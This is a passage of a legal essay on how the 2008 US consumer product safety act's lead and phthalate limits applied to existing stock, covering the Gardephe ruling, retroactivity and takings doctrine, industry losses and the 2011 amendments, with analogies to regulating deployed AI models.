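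Gardephe's argument about timing was more specific. Congress had given firms 180 days between the act and the phthalate limits, presumably to sell their old stock and change their products. Under the CPSC's reading, a factory could make non-compliant toys until 9 February and shops could sell them for years, so the factory would have had little incentive to cut production during those six months. Public Citizen also complained that manufacturers could stockpile non-compliant toys up to the deadline.

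He went too far in adding that the agency's reading would make the 180 days "meaningless". Even if the ban covered only products made after the deadline, factories would need time to find other plasticisers and test new products. His point about stockpiling is more persuasive. The CPSC could have replied that it has the power to forbid stockpiling, but it can do so only by making a rule, and by the day of the hearing only eight of the 180 days remained.

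The congressional debates helped the judge less. He admitted that nobody had expressly discussed whether the phthalate limits covered existing stock. Many members had called both the lead and the phthalate provisions bans, often in the same sentence. This counts against the CPSC's claim that Congress had deliberately avoided banning phthalates, but it doesn't show that those members had considered existing stock.

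### Why the letter earned no deference

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts upheld a regulation if it was based on a reasonable reading of an unclear statute. For less formal opinions, courts followed the 1944 *Skidmore* decision and gave an opinion weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it was.

The CPSC claimed that courts always owe some deference to an agency's interpretation of a statute it administers. The groups replied that the agency had made no regulation and had neither heard nor answered public comments. Blumenthal's office agreed in a supporting brief, arguing that *Skidmore* was the relevant test if the letter deserved any deference (State of Connecticut, 2009). Gardephe took the same view. He had found the statute clear, so he did not need to consider the letter's merits, but he explained why it would have failed anyway.

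Gardephe first pointed to the two business days Falvey had taken, in which any agency would struggle to produce a fully considered opinion. He found that she had read the inventory exception without discussing the rest of section 2058, had overlooked the connection with state law, and had cited nothing to support her claim that Congress wanted to preserve past practice. Her argument about retroactivity was central to the letter, but the CPSC's lawyers effectively abandoned it at the hearing. Gardephe held that the limits were not retroactive because they applied only to future sales.

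Some of Gardephe's criticism was a little harsh. Falvey had had more than two business days to think about the question, because Michael Brown's letter of 4 November had pointed out the conflict between the prohibition on sales and the exception. Gardephe also wrote that her letter did not even mention the plain language of the prohibition, but the groups' opening brief quotes her as acknowledging that the law "makes it a prohibited act to offer products for sale". His underlying criticism is still fair, because she knew about the prohibition and did not explain why a general exception should override it.

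### How much authority does the ruling have?

On 6 February, the court set aside the November opinion and ruled that the CPSC had violated the CPSIA. The agency said the same day that it would comply. In a notice of 12 February, the CPSC (2009) told firms that the prohibition applied regardless of when products were made, so existing stock was also illegal to sell. It added that, because its resources were limited, it would focus enforcement on the products most likely to expose children to phthalates, such as bath toys and small plastic toys for young children.

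The CPSC did not appeal, as the Congressional Research Service reported that April, so no higher court reviewed Gardephe's reasoning. In the same month the government agreed to pay the two groups $78,000 for their legal costs, according to Justia's court record, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. et al v. United States Consumer Product* (2008).

The ruling has limited value as a precedent because a federal district judge's decision does not bind other courts, or even the same judge in a later case. Other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. The ruling's practical effect was much wider, because Gardephe had set aside the opinion that firms throughout the country were relying on, and the agency accepted the result.

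A court considering a different statute could use two of his points. Words that forbid sales after a given date normally cover existing goods, unless another provision exempts them. A general limit on an agency's rules does not necessarily limit rules the legislature writes itself. Much of the rest of his reasoning depended on details that another statute may not share, such as the heading about state law and the missing words in section 108. If Congress had copied the wording of section 106, the CPSC would have had a much stronger case.

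Gardephe was probably right, but he overstated how clear the statute was when he called it unambiguous. Brown had described the same provisions as contradictory, and Gardephe needed a long analysis of headings, neighbouring sections and omitted words to resolve the conflict. It would have been more accurate to call his reading the better of two possible ones.

In 2009 Gardephe had a legal reason to go further and call the statute unambiguous. Under *Chevron*, if he had found it ambiguous, the CPSC could have adopted Falvey's view again in a regulation. The Supreme Court had held in *Brand X* (2005) that a reasonable regulation of this kind could prevail even over a court's earlier interpretation, unless the court had found that the statute left no room for another reading. Gardephe's finding that the text was unambiguous therefore prevented the agency from trying again.

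The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is unclear, though an agency's view can still influence them under *Skidmore*. The phthalates result would have been the same under this rule, because Gardephe interpreted the text himself and gave the letter no deference. If anything, his task would be easier today, since he would only have to find the best reading, not show that it was the only one.

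The change matters more to an agency that takes greater care than the CPSC did. Before 2024, such an agency could propose a regulation exempting existing stock, take comments, and expect a court to uphold it if the statute was unclear and the exemption was reasonable. Now a court may reject the same regulation because it reads the statute differently than the agency does. An agency that wants to decide whether a new rule covers existing stock therefore needs a statute that gives it that choice.

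## Is a law retroactive if it forbids the future sale of goods already made?

A law that forbids the future sale of goods already made is generally not retroactive. Under US federal law, a statute is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to actions people completed before Congress enacted it. A ban on selling a toy after 10 February 2009 punishes nobody for having made the toy earlier. Falvey and Michael Brown nevertheless treated both the lead and the phthalate limits as retroactive if applied to existing stock.

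Whether such a law counts as retroactive matters because courts presume that Congress does not intend its laws to be retroactive. If it does count, a firm may keep selling stock it has already made unless the statute clearly forbids it. Otherwise, a court looks for the best reading of the statute's words.

### The presumption against retroactive laws

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned hospital payments under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In 1981 the health department changed the formula for the costs it would reimburse. A court struck down the change because the department had not invited public comment. In 1984 the department readopted the formula, applied it to a 15-month period that had begun in July 1981, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million.

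The justices unanimously ruled for the hospitals. They held that courts should not read a statute or regulation as retroactive unless its language requires that result. They also held that an agency generally cannot make retroactive regulations unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

The Court explained the presumption more fully in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had been sexually harassed at work, but the law at the time did not let her claim damages. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed employees to claim them. The Court refused to apply the new remedy to her case because, although the harassment was already illegal when it happened, damages would have added a new burden to past conduct.

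The Court reasoned that people should have a chance to know the law before they act. It also worried that a legislature could use a retroactive law to punish an unpopular group. But it accepted that Congress may have good reasons to pass one, such as responding to an emergency or stopping people from evading a new statute just before it passes. The presumption against retroactivity requires Congress to state clearly that it intends a law to be retroactive, which helps ensure that Congress itself has weighed the unfairness.

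A court applying *Landgraf* first asks whether Congress expressly stated which events the statute covers. If so, the court follows that instruction. If not, it asks whether applying the statute to earlier events would impair rights that someone had when he acted, increase his liability for past conduct, or impose new duties concerning transactions already completed. If it would, the statute does not apply to those events unless Congress clearly intended it to.

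A law can cause heavy losses without being retroactive under this test. In a footnote that Gardephe quoted, the Supreme Court gave the example of a gambling ban that harms someone who has begun to build a casino. The ban is not retroactive, because it applies only to future gambling. New property taxes and zoning rules can upset landowners' plans in the same way.

### The answer in the phthalates case

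Gardephe thought the phthalate limits were like the gambling ban because they made new conduct unlawful 180 days after Congress enacted them. A shop that sold a non-compliant bath toy in December 2008 had broken no federal phthalate limit, and the February deadline did not change that. The CPSC cited no case in which a court had treated a ban on future conduct as retroactive. It relied entirely on *Landgraf*, which was about remedies for past conduct.

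Falvey had argued that the stock was made before there was any sign of a limit. Gardephe replied that the Senate had been considering a phthalate ban by 4 March 2008, and that firms had clear notice once the CPSIA became law in August. Even on her reasoning, he wrote, the limits could be retroactive only for products made before 14 August. Bernard and colleagues had divided the stock at the same date in their brief for the two groups that sued. A factory that made a non-compliant toy in November 2008 knew, or could have known, that shops would have to stop selling it in February.

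Gardephe's discussion is somewhat weaker as a precedent because the CPSC's lawyers gave up the retroactivity argument at the hearing, so nobody fully argued the other side before him. He also didn't need the point to decide the case, because he had already found that Congress clearly meant to cover existing stock, which is enough under *Landgraf* even for a retroactive law.

His reasoning would also have helped Falvey's argument about lead. If a ban on future sales is not retroactive, she did not need a clear statement from Congress and only had to show that her reading of the statute was the better one.

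### The case for calling a sale ban retroactive

Brown told Falvey that her reading would turn goods that factories had legally made and firms had legally bought into contraband. He called the result "huge after-the-fact sanctions for past transactions undertaken in good faith". But under the lead limits, a shop risked a penalty only for selling the goods, or holding them for sale, after the deadline.

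*Landgraf*'s reference to rights that a party had when he acted gave Brown a better argument. A shop that bought toys in June 2008 had a right to resell them, and the ban took that right away. The Supreme Court also noted that the largest group of cases applying the presumption against retroactivity involved property or contracts.

An older case that the Court discussed, *Chew Heong v. United States* (1884), would have helped the shopkeeper. A Chinese labourer had left the country at a time when he could return without a certificate. Congress then barred labourers from re-entering without a certificate prepared when they left. The Court did not apply the requirement to him, although he had not yet returned when Congress passed it. The shopkeeper could similarly argue that he had bought his toys under the old rules and couldn't go back and have them made differently.

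The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012). A permanent resident had pleaded guilty to a crime in 1994, and a 1996 law then made it much harder for people with such convictions to return after a short trip abroad. The government argued that the law regulated his 2003 trip, but the majority held that it attached a new penalty to his earlier conviction. So Gardephe's distinction between past and future conduct is too simple to settle every case.

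Even so, *Vartelas* probably would not have helped the toy companies. The majority distinguished the case from laws that address dangers arising after their enactment, such as those that bar people convicted of sex offences against children from jobs with frequent contact with minors. The limits on lead and phthalates belong with these laws. Congress was trying to protect the child who would get the toy in March 2009, and the danger to that child did not depend on whether the factory had done anything wrong in January.

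Brown could also have cited the 1972 House report on the inventory exception, which used the phrase "retroactive effective date". Gardephe acknowledged that the report's author seemed to think a standard would be retroactive if it covered existing stock. But the committee was writing 22 years before *Landgraf*, and was explaining a bill rather than applying a legal test. The word shows that lawmakers did not want an agency to make existing stock unsaleable, so they wrote into the statute an exception that protects such stock whether or not a sale ban counts as retroactive.

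### Changing the future effect of a past act

In a separate opinion in *Bowen*, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished between changing the past legal effect of an earlier act and changing only its future effect. Suppose a family set up a trust when trust income was tax-free. If the Treasury now taxes the trust's future income, the trust becomes less attractive, but the family's past tax bills stay the same. Scalia called this "secondary" retroactivity and did not regard it as true retroactivity.

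He would have let the health department apply its new formula to the hospitals' future costs, even if they had signed long-term labour and supply contracts in reliance on the old one, but not to their costs from 1981. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling existing stock changes what a firm can do with its toys from now on, but doesn't make it illegal to have made or bought them.

Secondary retroactivity can still make an agency's regulation unlawful. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, lets courts set aside regulations that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Scalia thought a rule could fail this test if it unreasonably made worthless a large investment that a firm had made in reliance on the earlier rule. The court would consider whether the agency had acted reasonably, without presuming the rule invalid.

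No other justice joined his opinion, but lower courts have used the distinction. In *Mobile Relay Associates v. FCC* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a reorganisation of radio frequencies that had disappointed some licence holders, because it found the agency's decision reasonable. But appeals courts have not been consistent, partly because they define retroactivity differently.

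This kind of review would not have helped the toy companies, because Congress had set the lead and phthalate limits itself, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review acts of Congress. If the CPSC had adopted the same limits by regulation, and had the power to apply them to existing stock, a firm could have argued that the agency had unreasonably ignored the firm's losses. Similarly, an AI developer would have more grounds to challenge a regulator's decision to cover deployed models than the same decision by Congress.

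### Does the government have to pay for unsaleable goods?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The owner of a toy that can no longer be sold could argue that the government has in effect taken it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979).

The case concerned Native American artefacts made partly from the feathers of eagles and other protected birds. The artefacts were older than the laws protecting the birds, but federal regulations banned their sale. The Court first held that the laws covered these older objects. One of the laws expressly let people keep and transport such objects but did not mention selling them, and the Court took the omission as deliberate.

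The Court then held that the government owed the traders nothing. They could still keep the artefacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. The ban removed only one of an owner's several rights, though probably the most valuable one. The Court also gave little weight to the loss of future profits.

A toy company is worse off than the traders in one respect, because it has little use for 10,000 plastic ducks it can't sell, while a feathered headdress is still worth having. *Andrus* therefore does not fully resolve the objection of a company whose goods have become worthless.

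*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) comes closer. The Court held that a regulation that removes all economic value from land usually requires compensation. It added that owners of personal property should be aware that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. That remark fits unsold toys well, but the case was about land, so the remark was not part of the ruling.

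The Court had seemed to move away from *Andrus* in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987). It held that Congress had taken property without compensation when it prevented people from passing small shares of tribal land to their heirs. Scalia and two other justices wrote that the decision effectively limited *Andrus* to its facts, but three others wrote that it did not.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) set a firmer limit by requiring the government to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it had ordered them to hand over. The Court distinguished *Andrus* because the traders in that case had not had to surrender their artefacts. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Maryland did not have to pay owners when it banned not just the sale but the possession of devices that make guns fire faster, partly because owners did not have to hand the devices to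 the state or anyone else.

Under these decisions, a toy company would probably get no compensation for stock it could no longer sell. An AI developer would have an even weaker claim over a similar ban, because it could still use the model internally or adapt it to comply. Its claim would be stronger if the government made it hand over the trained parameters. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a developer may keep its parameters as a trade secret.

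### Three requirements for an AI model

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2026, and in 2027 Congress enacts a safety law requiring models to pass a certain test, which this model has not passed. Congress could ban the developer from offering the model in future, penalise it for the 2026 release, or order it to retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

**A ban on offering the model after 1 January 2028** would not ordinarily be retroactive, and it is the closest of the three to the phthalate limits. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over a network, so the provider supplies the service anew each day. A provider that kept offering the model after the deadline would break the law by what it did after that date. The ban would also cover an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, if the developer still offered the download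 after the deadline. It would not by itself make the developer responsible for copies downloaded earlier.

A federal ban is not retroactive just because it disrupts existing contracts, such as a promise by the developer to give customers access until 2030. State laws are easier to challenge because the Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts states from impairing contracts. Courts today do not treat that clause as an absolute bar, but a state that banned continued supply might have to defend its law under it too.

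The developer would have a better argument if the law required something it could have done only before release. Suppose the developer could offer the model in 2028 only if it had kept a certain record during training, and nobody could recreate that record afterwards. The developer could compare the record to the certificate in *Chew Heong*. Congress could answer that it was protecting people who would use the model in 2028, as the *Vartelas* majority allowed, but this answer would be less convincing if the record had little to do with the model's safety. Requiring a test that the developer can run on the existing model would avoid this problem.

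**A penalty for releasing the model in 2026** would be retroactive. The developer completed the release before the law existed and can't undo it to avoid the penalty. A court would not apply the penalty unless Congress had clearly provided for it. A higher fine for a release that was already illegal would also be retroactive. Landgraf's employer did not owe damages introduced after the harassment, even though the harassment was already illegal when it happened.

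Clear wording would not always make a retroactive penalty valid. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and the Supreme Court warned in *Landgraf* that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. Congress has more freedom to impose retroactive civil liability that is not punitive, but it must have a rational reason for applying the law to the past. Under *Bowen*, a regulator would need express power from Congress to make a retroactive rule.

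**An order to retrieve downloaded copies** is the hardest of the three to classify. The developer would do the work in 2028, and the copies might still be dangerous then. Under *Landgraf*, a new law can govern a court order about future conduct without being retroactive. But the developer would have this duty only because it had released the model in 2026. The order would therefore probably count as a new duty concerning a completed transaction, and a court would require clear wording from Congress.

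Congress can provide that wording. The recall power that Brown cited to Falvey, for example, covers products firms sold before the ban. The federal Superfund law of 1980 on contaminated land also makes companies pay to clean up waste they dumped before the law passed. After *Landgraf*, a federal appeals court upheld this retroactive liability in *United States v. Olin Corp.* (1997) because it found that Congress had clearly intended it.

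A retrieval order would be harder to defend if the developer could not comply. A manufacturer can offer refunds to people who return a toy, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies and has no way to delete them. If the law fined the developer for each copy it failed to retrieve, the developer could argue that the fine punished it for the 2026 release. Congress could weaken that argument by requiring only steps the developer can take, such as removing its own download links and warning the users it can identify.

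## What did applying the lead limits to old stock cost, and why did Congress pull back?

From 10 February 2009, shops could no longer legally sell children's products above the lead limit, even those bought before Congress passed the CPSIA. On 28 January, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009), a coalition under the National Association of Manufacturers had asked the CPSC to delay the lead limits for 185 days, or until 90 days after it had finished the rules for applying them. The CPSC refused on 5 February. Mulock reported that Nord agreed the date was "problematic for many" but replied that only Congress could change it.

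### Limits without test records

The commissioners did have some control over testing and certification, and on 30 January they voted 2 to 0 to suspend enforcement of many of the act's requirements for a year. The suspension covered tests for lead in a product's material, for phthalates and for the new toy standards. Lead paint, cribs, pacifiers, small parts and children's metal jewellery still needed testing, because the CPSC had already published requirements for the laboratories that would test them.

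The limits themselves stayed in force. That April, the Congressional Research Service warned that a manufacturer or importer whose product exceeded them could still face civil and criminal penalties and private lawsuits. In theory, a state could still enforce even the testing rules.

Shops therefore had to obey a limit without records showing whether their stock met it. The suspension made little difference to most old stock, because goods made before 12 November 2008 had never needed a certificate. It mainly affected new goods, which could now also reach shops without a certificate. Small retailers did not have to test anything themselves, but the CPSC told them that the limits covered whatever they had in stock on 10 February, as Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Delays Lead Testing, Certification Requirements* (2009) reported.

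Finding out whether old stock met the limits was expensive. Michael Brown had told Falvey in his November letter that many distributors and retailers stocked more than 25,000 different products. Lead in a toy isn't visible, and a laboratory's result for one toy might not hold for the next one on the shelf, which could have come from a different batch. Testing also carried a legal risk, because a firm that found too much lead had to tell the CPSC immediately and generally could not export the goods instead.

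### What the CPSC accepted in place of a test

On 6 February the CPSC (2009) announced how it would enforce the lead limits. It promised not to penalise anyone for selling certain goods that rarely contain lead, even if an item turned out to exceed 600 ppm. These goods were textiles, ordinary children's books printed after 1985, and products made of materials such as wood, cotton, wool and some metals. Shops could therefore rely on a product's material or a book's printing date instead of a laboratory report. The CPSC would also accept a manufacturer's judgement that a child could not reach a part containing lead, if that judgement rested on a reasonable reading of the law.

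A seller lost this protection if it actually knew that an item was over the limit, or if it kept selling the item after a warning from the agency. The condition is sensible, but it gave shops a reason not to test their stock, because a shop that sold a blanket after a test showed it was over the limit would lose the protection.

The protected categories were also narrow. The staff's *Draft Statement of Commission Enforcement Policy on Section 101 Lead Limits*, which the CPSC attorney Martin (2009) sent to the commissioners, left out clothes with plastic or metal fasteners that might contain lead, such as zips, snaps and buttons. It covered a plain cotton blanket but not a child's pair of jeans. Under the policy, sellers usually still needed to know how much lead was in a plastic doll or metal toy car made in 2007.

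Large retailers responded by demanding tests from their suppliers. In December 2009 the commissioners, now five, voted 4 to 1 to extend the suspension for lead content to February 2011. In the statements attached to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2009), Anne Northup, who supported the extension, wrote that some retailers insisted on different laboratories, so the official test could be the third, fourth or fifth on the same product. Adler, who voted against it, wanted the suspension to end in August 2010 because he thought a longer one would put firms that were already testing at a disadvantage. Both accounts suggest that the big chains enforced the limits on new goods while the agency was still writing its rules because they were liable for what they sold. The accounts don't suggest that anyone had found a cheap way to check old goods.

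### How much did firms lose?

The $500 million estimate comes from Brown's letter. One of his clients, a retailer with thousands of stores, thought its affected stock could be worth that much. Another feared that its stock at risk was worth more than its capital, and that it might default on its loans. Brown used these figures to argue that the agency should change its position, but he named neither client and did not show how they had reached their figures.

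The $500 million was also the value of the stock in question, not the loss, which depended on the state of the retailer's records as well as on the amount of lead in the goods. Brown conceded that "the great majority" of children's products in inventory might meet the 600 ppm limit. Suppose that nine tenths of the retailer's stock complied. If the retailer could identify the other tenth, it would lose goods worth $50 million, plus the cost of testing. If it couldn't, it might have to give up all the stock or sell it and risk a penalty.

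Trade groups offered larger totals. Carter Keithley, president of the Toy Industry Association, told a rally that toy companies had suffered more than $1 billion in damage to their inventory and faced another billion in losses, according to Powersports Business' *Far-reaching effects of lead law go beyond the powersports industry*. Overlawyered's *CPSIA* (2009), from a blog that campaigned against the law, cited an industry survey as showing that toy businesses had already lost more than $2 billion. These appear to be the same $2 billion, though Keithley described the second billion as losses still to come.

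Overlawyered also reported that two clothing groups estimated $700 million in stranded stock, and that makers of off-road vehicles forecast $1 billion in losses by the end of 2009. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because they measure different things, and all of them came from industries that wanted the law changed. The vehicle makers included the effect of a ban on their new products as well as their old ones. Only the clothing figure and the first half of Keithley's refer specifically to stock.

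Companies can less easily inflate losses in their accounts than in a survey. Shares in the children's clothing chain Gymboree fell 40 per cent overnight in March 2009, after it reported large write-offs of inventory. But it also reported falling sales and margins, in the middle of a deep recession.

In *Industry-Raised Arguments Against CPSIA*, Public Citizen, the consumer group that had sued over phthalates, describes the complaints about inventory as attempts to sell "unsafe products". That also assumed too much, because nobody had tested most of the stock.

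Adler looked for better numbers but concluded in January 2010 that he could not reliably estimate the economic impact, partly because the recession had caused some of the losses that firms attributed to the law. He still called the impact "substantial and far-reaching." When the CPSC's staff attempted an estimate for Congressman John Dingell in March 2009, they warned that their data were anecdotal and unverified. Adler's conclusion deserves more trust than any of the totals because he strongly supported the CPSIA and had no reason to exaggerate its cost.

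### Motorcycles for children

In February 2009, dealers removed motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles (ATVs) built for children 12 or younger from their showrooms because some metal parts contained more lead than the limits allowed. The manufacturers asked for an exemption, but the act required them to show that children would absorb no lead from the parts.

Adler traced the odd history of this test. In the Senate's original bill, it applied only to lead crystal in jewellery. Jewellers had argued that crystal released no lead even if a child swallowed it, so a standard of zero must have seemed easy for them to meet. Congress later widened the exemption to other products. Then tests showed that crystal did release lead. The CPSC later refused exemptions for the vehicles, for bicycles and, by 4 votes to 1, for a toy tractor with brass collars. Adler thought the products eligible for this exemption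 were close to a "null set".

Nord voted on 3 April to refuse the vehicle makers' request. In her statement, which the motocross magazine Racer X (2009) reprinted, she accepted their evidence that the lead helped strengthen the metal and that they had no suitable substitute. The agency's staff had not concluded that the lead endangered children's health. Their "bigger safety concern than lead exposure" was that parents would buy adult ATVs for their children instead, and that more children would be injured or killed. Nord wrote that the law nevertheless left her no choice.

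She then told her staff not to enforce the limits against these vehicles for a year. Refusing the exemption made this possible, because the CPSIA restricted the agency's power to suspend enforcement while it was considering one. Thomas Moore, the other commissioner, agreed two weeks later. In Racer X's *CPSC Commissioner Votes for Stay of Enforcement* (2009), he explained that he was weighing Congress's wish to keep children away from lead against the danger of children riding vehicles that were too big for them or in bad repair.

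CPSC published the formal suspension in May as its *Notice of Stay of Enforcement Pertaining to Youth Motorized Recreational Vehicles* (2009), and it was to last until 1 May 2011. Under the plan the Congressional Research Service described, any vehicle made by that date would be protected from enforcement for life, along with its replacement parts. The agency had in effect used its enforcement policy to adopt a rule based on date of manufacture for one kind of product. But it could not stop the states from enforcing the limits against dealers, and Nord could only hope that the attorneys general would hold off too.

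This episode is a strong argument against the exemption test, but only weakly supports leaving existing stock out of the law. A motorcycle built in March 2009 failed the lead limit for the same reason as one built in 2007. If the limit had applied only to motorcycles made after a certain date, dealers could have sold the ones they already had, but they could not have legally replaced them with new ones for ten-year-olds.

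### What did children gain?

The CPSC announced 162 toy recalls in 2008 and 41 in 2009, and recalls involving lead fell from 85 to 14, according to its speech *TIA International Toy Fair* (2010).

The fall in recalls is more impressive because the limits had tightened over the same period, which made more toys liable to recall. But the number of recalls also depends on how hard firms and the agency look for violations, and in 2008 they were looking very hard after the scandals of the previous summer. The toys that Mattel recalled in 2007 had broken a paint rule from the 1970s, so better enforcement of old law could explain part of the fall. Shops may also have reduced the number of recalls by throwing out doubtful toys before February 2009.

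The effect on children's bodies is harder to establish. Adler pointed out that most childhood lead poisoning comes from old house paint, and from soil and dust contaminated by paint and leaded petrol. American children's blood lead levels had also been falling for decades before the CPSIA, so a further fall after 2009 would not show that safer toys were responsible. Changes in phthalate levels are similarly hard to attribute to toys, because people also take in phthalates from food and cosmetics.

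Adler tried to estimate the lead risk to a child who sucks a zip. The CPSC soaked a part in salt water for six hours, calculated how much lead came out per minute, and treated each minute as a minute in a child's mouth. Young children mouthed typical objects for an average of 37 minutes a day, but apparently mouthed zips for much less. Scientists commonly treated a rise in blood lead of 1 microgram per decilitre as the point of concern, because some studies linked it to the loss of about one IQ point. As far as Adler could tell, nobody had tested a representative set of zips, but his "best guess" was that the risk was low.

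Neither the recall figures nor Adler's review separates the benefit of removing old stock from the benefit of the limits themselves. Separating them would be difficult because both began on the same day nationwide. A researcher would need to know how much of the old stock was over the limit, how long it would have taken to sell, and how much lead children would have absorbed from it. Brown's letter suggests that firms did not know how much of their old stock was over the limit.

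Adler judged that covering old stock had removed "some potential harm to children", at "perhaps an unnecessarily large cost", and that a narrower rule would probably not have increased the risk significantly. He had read the studies and talked to both sides, but he had no measurements to support this opinion.

### What the commissioners asked Congress to do

In March 2009, weeks after the first deadline, Nord suggested that Congress amend the act to cover only goods made after its requirements took effect, except where the CPSC found that older goods endangered children's health, according to the trade magazine Earnshaw's (2009). Moore called legislative fixes "premature" until the President had appointed a third commissioner, in a letter to Dingell (CPSC, 2009).

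In December 2009, Congress asked the CPSC to recommend improvements to the lead provisions. The agency, which by then had five commissioners, sent a unanimous report on 15 January 2010. The commissioners asked for more freedom to grant exemptions, and Kelley Drye's *CPSC Reports to Congress on Recommended Changes to CPSIA* lists children's ATVs, bicycles, sports equipment and ordinary books among the products they had in mind. They also recommended that the 100 ppm limit, due in August 2011, apply only to products made after it took effect. Mondaq's *CPSC Proposes Changes to Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act Citing Enforceability Problems* notes that they made no specific proposal on testing costs for small firms.

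Despite their unanimity, the commissioners disagreed about exemptions. Nord wrote, in a passage summarised in Overlawyered's *CPSC reports to Congress on CPSIA* (2010), that the report did not explain how the new flexibility should work because the commissioners could not agree. Adler (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the Commission Report to Congress*, wanted the agency to ask whether a product truly needed its lead, whether the lead did demonstrable harm, and how long the exemption should last. Another commissioner, in Safety and Common Sense's *My Recommendations to Congress* (2010), feared that exempting products whose lead served a purpose would turn the CPSC into an agency that approved products before sale, and wanted exemptions that firms could use without asking permission.

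In his longer statement a week later, Adler wrote that if he had drafted the CPSIA, he would have let shops sell some existing goods where the risk was small and the cost of compliance very high. But by 2010 he opposed a general repeal, because many companies had already destroyed large amounts of stock and changed their production to obey the law. A repeal would have penalised them and perhaps helped less responsible competitors. The 100 ppm limit was different because nobody had yet scrapped anything to meet it.

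### The change of August 2011

Congress did not act on the report for another year and a half. In July 2011 the CPSC voted 3 to 2 that it lacked the evidence to find the 100 ppm limit unachievable for any product or category. The limit would therefore apply from 14 August to retailers and distributors as well as manufacturers. Manufacturers protested, and both houses passed a bill in early August, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *CPSIA Lead Limits Reformed, Enforcement Begins*. President Obama signed it on 12 August, two days before the deadline.

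U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) restricted each lead limit to children's products "manufactured after the effective date of such respective limit", except for the limits of 600 and 300 ppm, which still applied to older products. A toy made in 2010 with 200 ppm of lead, which would have become illegal to sell on 14 August 2011, could therefore stay on the shelf, while one made in 2008 with 400 ppm remained illegal. The act left in place Gardephe's ruling that the phthalate limits covered existing stock.

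Congress also rewrote the exemption that the vehicle makers had failed to get. The CPSC must now grant one if the applicant proves that the product cannot practicably be made without the lead, that a child is unlikely to put the product or part in the mouth, and that the exemption would cause no measurable rise in children's blood lead. Makers of off-road vehicles no longer need to apply, because Congress removed those vehicles from the lead limits altogether. It also set separate limits for the metal parts of bicycles and exempted most second-hand goods.

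The drafters had evidently learned from the dispute over inventory. They wrote a date of manufacture into the 100 ppm limit and said an exemption would apply "regardless of the date of manufacture" unless the CPSC decided otherwise, so people could tell which goods each provision covered without an opinion from the general counsel.

### Did Congress change its mind about old stock?

The 2011 act could be read as an admission that covering existing goods had been a mistake. Congress dropped the policy for the 100 ppm lead limit, the first limit where it still could, on the unanimous advice of the agency that had tried to carry it out. The Toy Association's *An Open Letter* had complained of "unwarranted retroactivity", and on this limit the industry got what it wanted.

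The wording counts against this reading. If Congress had rejected the policy itself, it could have used a shorter sentence that made every lead limit apply by date of manufacture. Instead it named the first two limits and kept them as they were. It also did not reverse the phthalate ruling, though it had had two and a half years to do so.

Perhaps, then, Congress kept applying the limits to old stock for the worst goods and stopped where there was less to gain. For a 100-gram metal part that already met the 300 ppm limit, applying the 100 ppm limit could remove no more than 20 milligrams of lead. The first limit had removed products that could contain any amount of lead. A similar part with 5,000 ppm would have contained 500 milligrams. Congress made a comparable distinction when it exempted second-hand goods, except for children's metal jewellery and anything the seller knew to be over the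 limit.

This reading fits the text better, but Congress could have written the same text for the reason Adler gives. By August 2011 firms had borne the cost of the first two limits and could not recover it. Repealing those limits for old stock would mainly have rewarded anyone who had kept illegal goods in a warehouse, while Congress could still prevent losses from the 100 ppm limit. A legislator could have voted for the act for that reason without any view on how dangerous the older goods were. The amendment does not give Congress's reasons, so we cannot tell from its wording which consideration mattered more.

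The difference would have mattered if Congress had reconsidered earlier. In January 2009 the oldest goods were just as hazardous, but Congress could still have spared the loss to firms that had not yet destroyed their stock. If it was concerned mainly with hazard, it would have kept the 600 ppm limit for the oldest goods, but if it was concerned mainly with avoidable losses, it might have let shops sell them.

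## Did the rules reach products already in homes, nurseries and hotels?

The lead and phthalate limits let families keep toys they already owned but restricted what thrift shops could later do with those toys. Congress went further with cribs, making child care centres and hotels replace the ones they were using.

A safety rule can apply to goods not yet made, to existing stock, or to goods in use, meaning those a buyer already has. Falvey's two opinions concerned existing stock. Suppose a shop had two of the toy cars with 800 ppm of lead in their axles and sold one on 9 February 2009. It could not legally sell the other the next day, but the family that bought the first could still let their child play with it, because the law did not prohibit owning or using such toys.

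The child with the first car was exposed to the same lead that the ban kept from other children. But a ban on keeping such toys would have been very hard to enforce, and the loss would have fallen on parents, who didn't know which of their toys were over the limit.

### Recalls

The CPSC has a separate power to order recalls of products people already own, though firms often recall products voluntarily in consultation with the agency. Before ordering a recall under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, the agency must offer a hearing and find that the product presents a substantial product hazard and that a recall is in the public interest. A breach of a safety rule counts as such a hazard only if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A defect can also count, even if the product breaks no rule, depending on how severe the risk is and how many defective products firms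 have sold.

The agency can then order the manufacturer, distributor or retailer to repair the product, replace it or refund the price, less an allowance for use if the owner has had it for a year or more. The firm also pays the owner's reasonable expenses. The CPSC does not have to compare the costs with the benefits.

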